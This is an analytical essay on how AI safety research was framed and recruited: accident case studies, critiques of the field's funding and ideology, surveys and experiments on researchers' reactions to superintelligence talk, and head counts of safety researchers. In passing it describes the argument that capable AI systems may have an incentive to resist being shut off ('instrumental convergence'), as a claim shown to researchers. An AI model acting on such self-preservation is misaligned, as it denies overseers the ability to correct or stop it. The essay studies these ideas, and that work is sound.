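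Two fatal crashes illustrate safe exploration, since both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but the operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, had been looking at a phone. Uber already had a way to catch inattentive operators, because managers could review their behaviour afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, found that managers "rarely did so" and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

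The other crash happened in Florida in 2016, when Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property that safety researchers call safe interruptibility. This did not prevent the crash, because he had come to rely on Autopilot too much and did not understand its limits. The investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes.

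Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private records and led to a lawsuit. In the broken vase example, the robot's designer wants the vase intact and forgot to say so, whereas Netflix stood to gain from the same data release that harmed its subscribers. No formula for penalising side effects will help if the person who sets the penalty profits from them. The subscribers could appeal to an unusually strong American law on video records, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without it.

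They add that some harms occur before a system does anything. Companies pay people badly to label disturbing images, collect millions of faces without permission to train facial recognition, and use a great deal of energy. A definition of accidents that begins with the system's behaviour excludes these harms.

A project at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston illustrates scalable oversight, the problem of an objective that takes too many resources to check. The hospital spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patients' records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and the resulting advice was often too general to be useful. The advice was also slow to reflect new evidence. When regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, they had results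 from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but a system that learned from large numbers of examples would not change its predictions because of four patients. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

A machine learning researcher could see this as a request for better ways of learning from few examples. Raji and Dobbe thought the task might have been unsuitable for machine learning. A related IBM project on genetic data did much better, because its records were structured and consistent and the task was to find patterns in them.

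Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute such accidents to a technical malfunction, but four or five hand-picked cases cannot support so broad a claim. The software failed in both crashes, and a car that recognised the pedestrian would not have killed her, however careless the managers were. Their narrower conclusion is much better supported. The investigators found causes that no amount of work on the five problems would have removed, and a researcher who knew the accidents only as failures of perception would not have looked for them.

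This criticism also matters to people who fear catastrophe. Managers who ignore their company's monitoring now will presumably still ignore it when the system being monitored is more dangerous. Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, has kept making this argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) directs it at the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the evidence.

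### Following the money

Raji and Dobbe left open how researchers had come to share such a narrow picture of safety. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began studying the field's growth in spring 2022. Ahmed (2023) explains in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* that they first identified the research, fellowships, institutions and community activities that funders were paying for, then described what these produced. They also read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their connections to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight.

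The full study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a student group, joins the forums, and takes a job building language models. She realises that the community that influenced major decisions in her life is also increasingly shaping how the technology industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

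Ahmed noticed that a growing number of newcomers to AI safety had no connection with effective altruism or longtermism, but still had to pass through institutions shaped by people with those commitments. One route in was through prize competitions, some of which offered as much as $1 million in total. Organisers increasingly held them at academic computer science conferences, which Ahmed describes as part of a broader effort to bring AI safety into mainstream computer science.

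Holding a well-funded contest at a computer science conference is reasonable evidence that the organisers wanted to recruit computer scientists, but not that they hid their reasons or that the entrants adopted them. A list of grants shows what funders chose to support, and their published statements show what they said they wanted. Establishing whether a funder preferred engineering language because it was accurate or because it was reassuring would require private correspondence or candid recollections like the Anthropic founder's.

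Starting from funding also affects what a study can find. Tracing grants from people with similar beliefs will tend to lead to people who know one another, and Ahmed did find "a tightly networked series of communities". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the journals, left out the forums, and found hundreds of papers with no such network behind them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they sampled different groups of people who use the same name for their work. Neither study shows how large the groups are relative to each other.

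Ahmed worries that the community's ideas could crowd out others and make work on, say, discriminatory hiring software seem less urgent. Her description of those ideas is not always fair. She writes that the British government's November 2023 safety summit looked "hundreds of years" ahead, but many of the people she describes expect dangerous systems within decades or even years. One commenter on her essay expected the field to become more varied instead. Because some of the risks now looked imminent, the commenter predicted that computer security specialists and other newcomers would soon outnumber the people already in the field and change its character.

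### The charge of a hidden philosophy

The full Princeton study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors argued that what people can say in mainstream computer science seems to depend on "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". On this account, technical language is respectable partly because people can't use it to ask who benefits.

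The same issue contained a much harsher paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", by computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of these beliefs, and that these descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They think many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

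Gebru and Torres propose a remedy close to ordinary engineering. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to give up on a machine that does everything. A bridge builder, for example, knows roughly what will cross the bridge. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains that nobody agrees on what AGI is, so it is hard to see what a complete test of it would contain. Pushmeet Kohli had similarly admitted that nobody knows what language would be enough to specify a machine that can attempt any task. Gebru and Torres see this difficulty, which Kohli treated as a research problem, as a reason to build something else.

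In defence of the seven ideologies, the writer Ozy Brennan describes them in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* as a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. The doubt is justified, because the people it covers disagree about the thing it is supposed to explain. MIRI, whose founder is a central figure in rationalism, wants governments to halt the most advanced AI, while others with similar beliefs are building it. The accusation of using safety language to evade accountability may fit some of the companies, but it fits MIRI badly. A Globaia note on the TESCREAL paper also limits the argument to the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

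Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it cannot show that a danger is unreal or that a piece of research is wrong. The empowerment formula in "Concrete Problems" measures the same quantity whatever its users think about future generations, and the button that cuts power to a million homes is a problem for all those users.

A philosophy can still influence a science without appearing in any of its papers, by influencing which problems get funded. Holden Karnofsky, for example, wanted to fund work like that in "Concrete Problems" because he was concerned about advanced AI. A student who took up one of the five problems with such a grant might never read any longtermist philosophy, yet a funder would have picked the problem partly because of it. Karnofsky gave his reasons publicly, which is a good answer to the charge of concealment. But Raji and Dobbe would still ask why nobody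 had offered the student a grant to study Uber's managers.

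## Does talk of superintelligence put researchers off?

Suppose that someone sends a message about AI safety to 100 machine learning researchers, hoping that some of them will end up working on catastrophic risk. Call the share who engage with the message $e$, and the share of those who go on to work on catastrophic risk $c$. The yield of the message is

$$y = e \times c.$$

Some invented numbers illustrate the model. If a message about cleaning robots and speech recognisers engages 40 percent of researchers, and 5 percent of those continue, it yields $0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$, or 2 researchers in 100. If a message that opens with superintelligence engages only 10 percent, but 30 percent of those continue, it yields 3 in 100. The second message yields more researchers even though it engages a quarter as many. If it engaged only 6 percent, it would yield 1.8 in 100, fewer than the first.

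The model leaves out a good deal, including any benefit from a researcher who makes cars safer in fog and any harm from a message that turns someone into an opponent. But it shows why people who agree that researchers dislike talk of superintelligence can still disagree about whether to avoid it. They may have different guesses about how much the dislike reduces $e$, or about whether a larger $c$ makes up for it. The share $e$ is easier to study, because a researcher decides within minutes whether to keep reading but may take years to change fields.

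### Getting a first hearing

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of them came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five were outside recommendations.

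The researchers were selected at random, but those who accepted were not typical. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the people contacted from the conferences replied, and that those who did were friendly, sociable people who had time to spare and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the fee. The invitation didn't mention AI safety. It described a study of how productive researchers see the future of AI, and offered sample questions such as what its largest benefits and risks might be. Nearly all the researchers ignored this invitation even though it offered payment and contained nothing alarming, so any message sent to strangers is likely to get few replies, whatever it says about superintelligence.

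Those who accepted did hear about the danger. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included two arguments (Gates, 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates asked whether each argument seemed valid and, in some interviews, whether the researcher would consider working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

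Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who replied, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it caused them to do something new in their work. These figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger, and they count against the idea that researchers stop listening as soon as somebody argues that advanced AI could be dangerous.

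The follow-up answers do not show how many researchers became more worried. The question was only whether the interview had had a lasting effect, so someone who came away more convinced that the fears were silly could truthfully have said yes. There was also no comparison group that spent an hour discussing ordinary safety problems, such as those of cleaning robots. Gates found it strange that none of the people who reported doing something new had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research. What researchers say just after hearing an argument may therefore be a poor guide to what they do later.

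Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen when he wrote *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), which draws on several years of conversations. He estimates that he had talked to between 100 and 200 people, from bachelor's students to senior faculty, most of them doctoral students. He counted short chats, long discussions, group meetings and invited talks. Many of the conversations began at a poster that he and a colleague presented to gatherings of about 150 and 200 doctoral students.

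He found people more open to the subject than he had expected, but most of them strongly disliked alarmism. They were less likely to take him seriously when he began with the risk of extinction. Some thought he wanted attention, or was using the size of the disaster to make up for a weak argument. People were more likely to be interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see inside a neural network. He compared their scepticism about extinction to his own when people say that nuclear power stations or fertiliser will wipe out civilisation. He can't think of a detailed way for either to do so, and his listeners couldn't think of one for AI.

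This is the clearest support for the engineering framing from anyone who tried both approaches, but Hobbhahn did not recommend avoiding the subject of catastrophe. A reader pointed out that his own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that was alarmist. Hobbhahn answered that many of his conversations did reach extinction, usually after about half an hour on other topics. He also thought that saying there are plausible arguments for the risk and that experts are very uncertain worked better than saying "We're all gonna die".

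One of his most reliable openings was about powerful future systems. He asked people to consider how good the language model GPT-3 already was, imagine a similar system ten years later, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood it or could control it. So his listeners seem to have objected less to the idea of very capable machines than to hearing about extinction before they knew how it could happen. Someone who avoids both topics to be safe may be leaving out more than they need to.

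Hobbhahn's evidence has weaknesses. He didn't assign openings at random, and he relied on his own impression of how each conversation went. His later conversations went better, but by then he had practised his pitch, become more senior and lowered his expectations, and AI had improved. He also said that even people who agreed the problem was big rarely changed what they did, and that many preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like AI safety. A well-received opening can therefore raise $e$ but leave the yield close to zero.

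Hobbhahn and Gates also differ on who is hardest to persuade. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had met only a few professors. In Gates's sample, age made little difference, and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). The two findings are compatible, since a junior researcher can be at a highly ranked university. But Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them probably arose by chance.

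Gates and Hobbhahn largely agree on what a good message contains. When Gates asked researchers about alignment work, they wanted to know which problems were close to their interests and skills. Gates concluded that people who want researchers to take up such work should bring them concrete projects instead of general philosophical ideas. Hobbhahn similarly would suggest, for example, reward function design to someone who worked on reinforcement learning and interpretability to someone who worked on neural networks. Neither piece of advice requires hiding why the project matters.

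### Reactions to particular texts

Gates then ran a small test of introductory readings with Collin Burns, another researcher concerned about AI safety. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022), they recruited randomly selected researchers who had papers at three machine learning conferences in 2021. Most of the texts had 28 readers, and some had 29 or 30. The readers rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

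A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt scored highest on the three ratings combined. A recorded talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, an academic machine learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. An essay by Ajeya Cotra scored lower, and a long report by Joseph Carlsmith scored lowest. Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns also admired both pieces. Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four other researchers.

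Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers preferred technical texts written for them by their peers. In written comments, the researchers complained about philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk and an emphasis on fear. They wanted evidence from experiments, and used "speculative" as a criticism.

This is weaker support for the engineering framing than it seems, because Steinhardt's posts mostly argue that larger AI systems behave in qualitatively new ways, and discuss risk only in part of the last post. One commenter pointed out that the posts never explicitly claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which makes them easy to agree with, and guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on with their career as before. Another noted that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Gates accepted that the texts differed in content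 as well as presentation, and that nobody had data on what researchers thought after reading them.

A rating therefore measures something narrower than engagement with AI safety. A researcher can enjoy an essay, agree with all of it and learn a lot without becoming more interested in catastrophic risk. Someone else might dislike Carlsmith's report, give it 2 out of 7 and still be thinking about it a month later. One reader suggested asking respondents how much the text had changed their minds instead of whether they agreed with it. That would have been an improvement, although Gates's interviews suggest that the survey would also need a follow-up some months later to check what researchers had done.

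Gates's talk also doesn't fit the simplest explanation of the ranking, because it shared second place even though, according to the first commenter, it was entirely about alignment and existential risk. It may have done well because it reported what machine learning researchers had said in interviews, and so answered viewers' likely objections. The viewers also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them. Gates doubted that this made them kinder, since they were quite willing to criticise in their written answers.

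A better test would include a text about AI that leaves out the danger, as a baseline for readers' reactions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that used such a text. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about one in ten responded. The 111 respondents included some safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the work. A few others were Field's LinkedIn contacts.

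Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Russell's was on the danger of machines whose goals do not match people's. Bill Joy's was an older warning about new technologies, mainly ones other than AI. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The control was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not discuss AGI or existential risk. Before and after reading, respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

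Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. On average, respondents became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the change was too small to be sure of. Russell's text was the most popular of the four. Some respondents were scathing about what they had read, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Aschenbrenner's scenario did not measurably turn readers against the subject, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Respondents' views on whether catastrophic risks were overstated had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With that much variation and such small groups, the average scores after reading two texts would have to differ by about 0.7 of a point to reach statistical significance. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading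 is more sensitive, but the study could still easily have missed a moderate effect.

Field reports that 24 people didn't get past the reading, but not how many gave up on each text. If most of them gave up on Aschenbrenner and few on the magazine article, that would be direct evidence that alarming texts put researchers off. The results also leave out anyone put off by the email itself, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer it. That is also a reason for caution about the finding that 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

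Field thinks that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term covers the tendency to avoid being shut down that the Puerto Rico priorities document described. Respondents who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, though the correlation was weak. If learning about such ideas makes people more concerned, then avoiding them has a drawback, because researchers stay unfamiliar with the arguments. But the correlation may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and a survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two explanations.

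### Who is speaking

Researchers also react to who the author is. One commenter on the reading test thought that status could explain nearly all the readers' complaints, since the same claim seems deep coming from a respected colleague but speculative coming from a stranger. The commenter suggested testing this by showing the same texts under different names. Gates agreed that standing in the field was important, but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to run that test. Hobbhahn had also noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take a blog post seriously but would take a paper seriously even if it had not been peer-reviewed. "Concrete Problems" was one of the papers he liked to send them.

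Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) places the choice of speaker within a broader account of how to influence AI researchers. Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use constraints or incentives to make researchers build beneficial AI even if they don't want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to. He argues that earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures, but that researchers' motives are at least as important because they can determine whether a constraint works. For example, researchers may comply only grudgingly with a rule they resent.

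Baum's intrinsic measures include cultivating a norm among AI researchers that they ought to build beneficial systems, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing the message so that beneficial AI sounds appealing, and stigmatising AI that isn't beneficial. "Concrete Problems" combined an appealing frame with respected messengers, so we can't tell from its reception which of the two helped. Stigma seems the most likely of these measures to backfire, because a researcher who hears that work like hers could end civilisation may well take it as an accusation, even if the speaker didn't mean it as one.

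Baum wanted anyone promoting beneficial AI to study the social psychology of AI research communities. He was well placed to learn how safety advocates saw those communities, since he thanks Amodei and Jaan Tallinn for conversations and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. When Baum interviewed him in 2016, Amodei said he thought many researchers cared about the effects of their work but found superintelligence remote, speculative and perhaps a little odd, and far removed from the systems they were building. In his account, their reluctance had little to do with hostility.

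Oren Etzioni's praise for "Concrete Problems" fits this explanation. In the transcript that Conn introduced, Amodei recalls a news article in which Etzioni said of the paper, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought vagueness had been the main obstacle for sceptics like Etzioni.

Etzioni is only one researcher, and Amodei was quoting him from memory as evidence that his own paper had been well received. Etzioni had also signed the Puerto Rico letter, so he was already willing to support safety research in general terms. He praised the people asking the questions as well as the questions themselves, and might have been less enthusiastic if Bostrom had asked them. Praising a paper is also much less of a commitment than deciding to work on the problems in it. Still, his response shows that a prominent opponent of talk about extinction could warmly welcome safety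 research presented as engineering.

### Now that governments use the word

Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's account date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The word "superintelligence" has since become much less strange. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title shows only that politicians and executives now use the word in public. It isn't evidence of what they believe about the danger, and still less of what researchers believe.

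AI companies now talk about superintelligence, which changes what a researcher risks by using the word. A doctoral student who brought it up in 2016 might have seemed to be repeating a philosopher's thought experiment, but in 2026 she is using the vocabulary of companies that may hire her. That should reduce the embarrassment that kept people quiet, but it could also give researchers a new reason for distrust, because the word now reminds them of corporate advertising and politics. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

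About a year after his original account, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive, and that the idea of building something smarter than humans without knowing how to control it had turned out to be "quite intuitively scary". By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He thought probably fewer than one in ten of them changed what they did, which was still more than he had expected.

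*AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a message test by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points the other way. Among its 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test looked at what might move the public to civic action, and a machine learning researcher deciding what to work on is in a different position. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will find talk of extinction persuasive once they are used to hearing about advanced AI.

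Field's survey, which also came after ChatGPT, is the most relevant recent evidence because its respondents worked in AI. Field found no sign that an alarming text puts them off. But the survey can't show that attitudes have changed, because nobody gave the same texts to a similar group in 2016 or 2022.

### An experiment on first messages

An experiment could answer much of this question by varying the first message that researchers receive. The organisers would invite a random sample of authors from recent machine learning conferences to a paid call about one research problem, such as networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs. One version of the invitation would describe failures of present systems. A second would add that the same failures might be far more serious in much more capable systems. A third would also say that they could lead to human extinction. In each group, half of the invitations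 would come from a well-known machine learning researcher and half from someone unknown, so that the organisers could measure the effect of the sender separately.

After the call, everyone could apply for a small grant to work on the problem. Before anyone applied, the organisers would tell them all why they were funding the work. This would answer most of the objection that reticence is dishonest, and it would show how many people withdrew after learning the reason. The share who took the call would give $e$. Two years later, judges who did not know which invitation each person had received would decide who was working on catastrophic risk, which would give $c$.

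Measuring $e$ alone would require only a small sample. If the true shares were the invented 40 and 10 percent, about 32 researchers per message would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference between yields of 2 and 3 in 100 would take about 3,800 researchers per message, or 11,400 for all three versions, which is more than ten times as many people as Field emailed. If colleagues compared their invitations, the organisers would need even more, because they would have to assign whole laboratories to the same version. A sample of that size is possible, since the AI Impacts project, which Field cites as the largest survey of its kind, already surveys thousands of researchers.

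## Did the framing bring in researchers who would not have come otherwise?

Nobody ran an experiment in 2016 to test which researchers the engineering framing recruited, so the evidence has to come from grant records, head counts, surveys and people's accounts of their own careers.

Many more people worked on AI safety in 2020 than in 2015, but it is hard to tell how many came because of the engineering framing, since several things that could have attracted them arrived almost together. OpenAI opened at the end of 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following March. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project also gave $5.5 million that year to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A student who joined the centre in 2017 might have come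 because of the paper, the money or the Go match, and might not know which.

AI was also growing as a profession. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a classifier to identify about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development from January 2010 to February 2026. As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 AI developers has always been inclined to work on safety. If the workforce grew from 50,000 to 500,000, the number of safety researchers would rise from 50 to 500 without any persuasion.

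### The 2015 grant round

The best-documented attempt to bring in outsiders is the grant competition that followed the Puerto Rico conference. Conn reports that it drew nearly 300 applications from around the world and that the 37 winning teams shared about $7 million. Elon Musk provided most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy considered these the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

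The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited applications and repeated the open letter's language about making AI "robust and beneficial" and about concrete research that could start at once. It also offered money, so an application shows only that a team was willing to describe its plans in those terms for a chance of a grant.

The effect of the money can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the framing, though. The Future of Life Institute said that Musk decided to fund the programme after seeing so many leading researchers endorse the letter. If so, the mild wording attracted the signatures that led to the funding, and researchers who came for the money came indirectly because of the framing. But Musk might have paid anyway, since he was already worried enough about an intelligence explosion to speak about it at the conference.

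The fullest assessment of the grants is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half into the projects. Open Philanthropy's staff judged nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. Four others seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who, staff thought, were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Six went to policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have gone ahead too. Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and its summer programme. If these groups do not overlap, eight grants belong to none of them.

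Open Philanthropy judged that the work behind about a quarter of the grants probably depended on the competition. It had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. It also wasn't neutral, because it had helped to pay for the grants and its assessment relies on the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition.

A grant can also make a project possible without recruiting the researcher to AI safety. Many of the projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. A professor can accept a grant of that size without changing fields.

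The staff had also become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Marius Hobbhahn later met academics who preferred to redescribe their existing research as safety work. The engineering framing makes this easy because it presents safety as ordinary machine learning. The grantees produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or took part in 87 workshops, but they would have done some unknown share of this anyway without calling it safety.

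Knowing which grantees were new to safety and which stayed would help. Several were clearly not new. Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI, Russell had helped to organise the conference, and Paul Christiano had attended it. Russell and Christiano both stayed, but neither had needed recruiting. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, may have been a newcomer. Thomas Dietterich may have been one too, although he had already signed the open letter. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects in its assessment, to protect their reputations, so an outsider can't tell whether Veloso or Dietterich was among its nine.

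The competition may also have lost some of the people it most wanted. Its organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets contributed to this, and thought they might also help explain why the winning proposals included rather little deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Deep learning researchers were a large part of the audience for "Concrete Problems" a year later.

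Some effects of the letter and the grants would be hard to trace even with complete records. The grant programme supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt ran at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Researchers who answered that call might have become interested in safety because of the letter without having read it.

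In August 2016 Dario Amodei offered more direct evidence of interest. In the conversation that Conn introduced, he told Seth Baum that since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people had said they wanted to work on these topics, some of them new to machine learning and others more experienced. "Concrete Problems" had come out two months earlier, so it may have prompted their interest. But Amodei did not say how many people there were or whether they had been worried about AI safety before they read the paper. Some may also have been hoping for a job at OpenAI, a well-funded laboratory that he had just joined.

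### Counting the field

Head counts might at least show whether the field grew faster after 2016. The published estimates are rough and don't all cover the same people.

| Year | Estimate | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At most 30 | People researching existential risk from AI | Recollection of someone in the field |
| 2017 | About 30 | AI safety researchers | Rough estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours |
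| 2020 | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers | Figure in a Vox article |
| 2022 | About 100 | AI safety researchers | Todd's estimate of ten groups of about ten people |
| 2022 | About 300, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,500 | People reducing existential risk from AI, technical or not | 80,000 Hours' estimate from a database |
| 2022 | About 300 | Full-time equivalents in technical research on existential risk | Adding up the estimated staff of each organisation and independent researchers |
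| 2025 | About 600 | Full-time equivalents in technical safety | Adding up the estimated staff of 67 organisations |

The estimates for 2022 differ by a factor of three, so the jump from 50 people in 2020 may come largely from different ways of counting. The definitions also exclude many possible recruits. The organisation-by-organisation count for 2022 left out work such as making self-driving cars safe, so it would not include Ben, the image researcher in the fog example.

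The same author made both counts, of about 300 and 600 full-time equivalents, by listing organisations and estimating their staff from team pages, LinkedIn and publications. The author also drew curves for earlier years, but the 2025 curve is a poor test of the framing because it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. It therefore includes Google DeepMind's estimated 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010, when DeepMind began. When a reader objected that the resulting figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high, the author agreed.

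The 2022 curve used a different assumption, that each organisation had added the same number of staff every year since its founding. Neither curve can show whether existing organisations began hiring faster after June 2016, because nobody had counted their staff year by year.

The method also misses many of the people the framing was most likely to reach. A researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre complained that one such count badly understated the centre's staff, and suggested describing the total as the number of people working at AI safety organisations. That count would probably leave out a professor in an ordinary computer science department who read "Concrete Problems" and now spends a third of her time on reward hacking.

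Even at face value, the 2025 curve shows modest growth of 21 percent a year. One reader compared this with research on AI capabilities, which they thought was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, partly because the number of machine learning papers had been doubling every two years. On those figures, safety was a shrinking part of machine learning. But the comparison is shaky, because inflated numbers for the early years make the growth in safety research look slower than it was.

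By 2026 there was no obvious shortage of people who wanted to enter the field. One forecast had 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing AI safety research fellowships that year, and many of the fellowships reportedly accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. When a programme has a fixed number of places and rejects 97 percent of applicants, attracting one more mostly changes who gets a place. A persuasive framing could still improve the quality of the entrants, but it would add few people to the total. An extra willing person probably made more difference in 2015. Amodei judged in 2016 that too few researchers had been working on such problems the year before, though by August he thought more were arriving.

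### What people say brought them in

Asking people why they came should be more informative than counting them. In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering work meant to improve the long-run future, which includes AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that the influences that did best across several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. OpenAI and the discussion site LessWrong came slightly lower.

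Amodei had described two writers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as coming from outside machine learning. The median respondent first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's, in 2015, so about half had done so before "Concrete Problems" existed. A few first came across the ideas in a class, but only one of those classes was in computer science. This suggests that many people reached the field by routes that owed little to the engineering framing.

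The survey is much less informative about how many others the framing brought in. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew, and the 34 influences it asked about were all part of effective altruism or close to it. It probably would not have invited a robotics professor who took up safe exploration after reading "Concrete Problems". The survey would also have missed most of the newcomers without ties to effective altruism whom Shazeda Ahmed noticed.

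Rose also warns that the survey covers success stories and includes very little about people who started towards this work and turned away. But most of the influences it recorded seem to date from 2015 to 2018, the right period for judging "Concrete Problems".

On one of the survey's measures, direct contact with particular people received about 30 percent of the credit, twice as much as books, blog posts and other content. This could hide some of the framing's effect. Suppose a student starts working on safety because her supervisor suggested a problem from "Concrete Problems". She will credit her supervisor, and may not know where the problem came from.

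### Three careers

Individual accounts make it easier to check whether someone was already worried. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with two engineers who had joined OpenAI by very different routes.

Daniel Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism. By the end of his computer science degree at MIT, he was convinced that AI would probably have a huge effect on the world, and he wanted a career that helped. He began a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford but went on leave after two weeks, partly because he had no research plan that he thought would make much difference. He then spent about six weeks reading reinforcement learning papers and reproducing some of them, and OpenAI's safety team hired him.

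MIRI had also offered Ziegler a job. If OpenAI's experimental programme had not existed, he would quite likely have worked on safety at MIRI, so the programme doesn't seem to have brought him into the field. But it affected what he worked on. He chose OpenAI because he found its approach the most promising, and he could join an existing agenda instead of inventing one.

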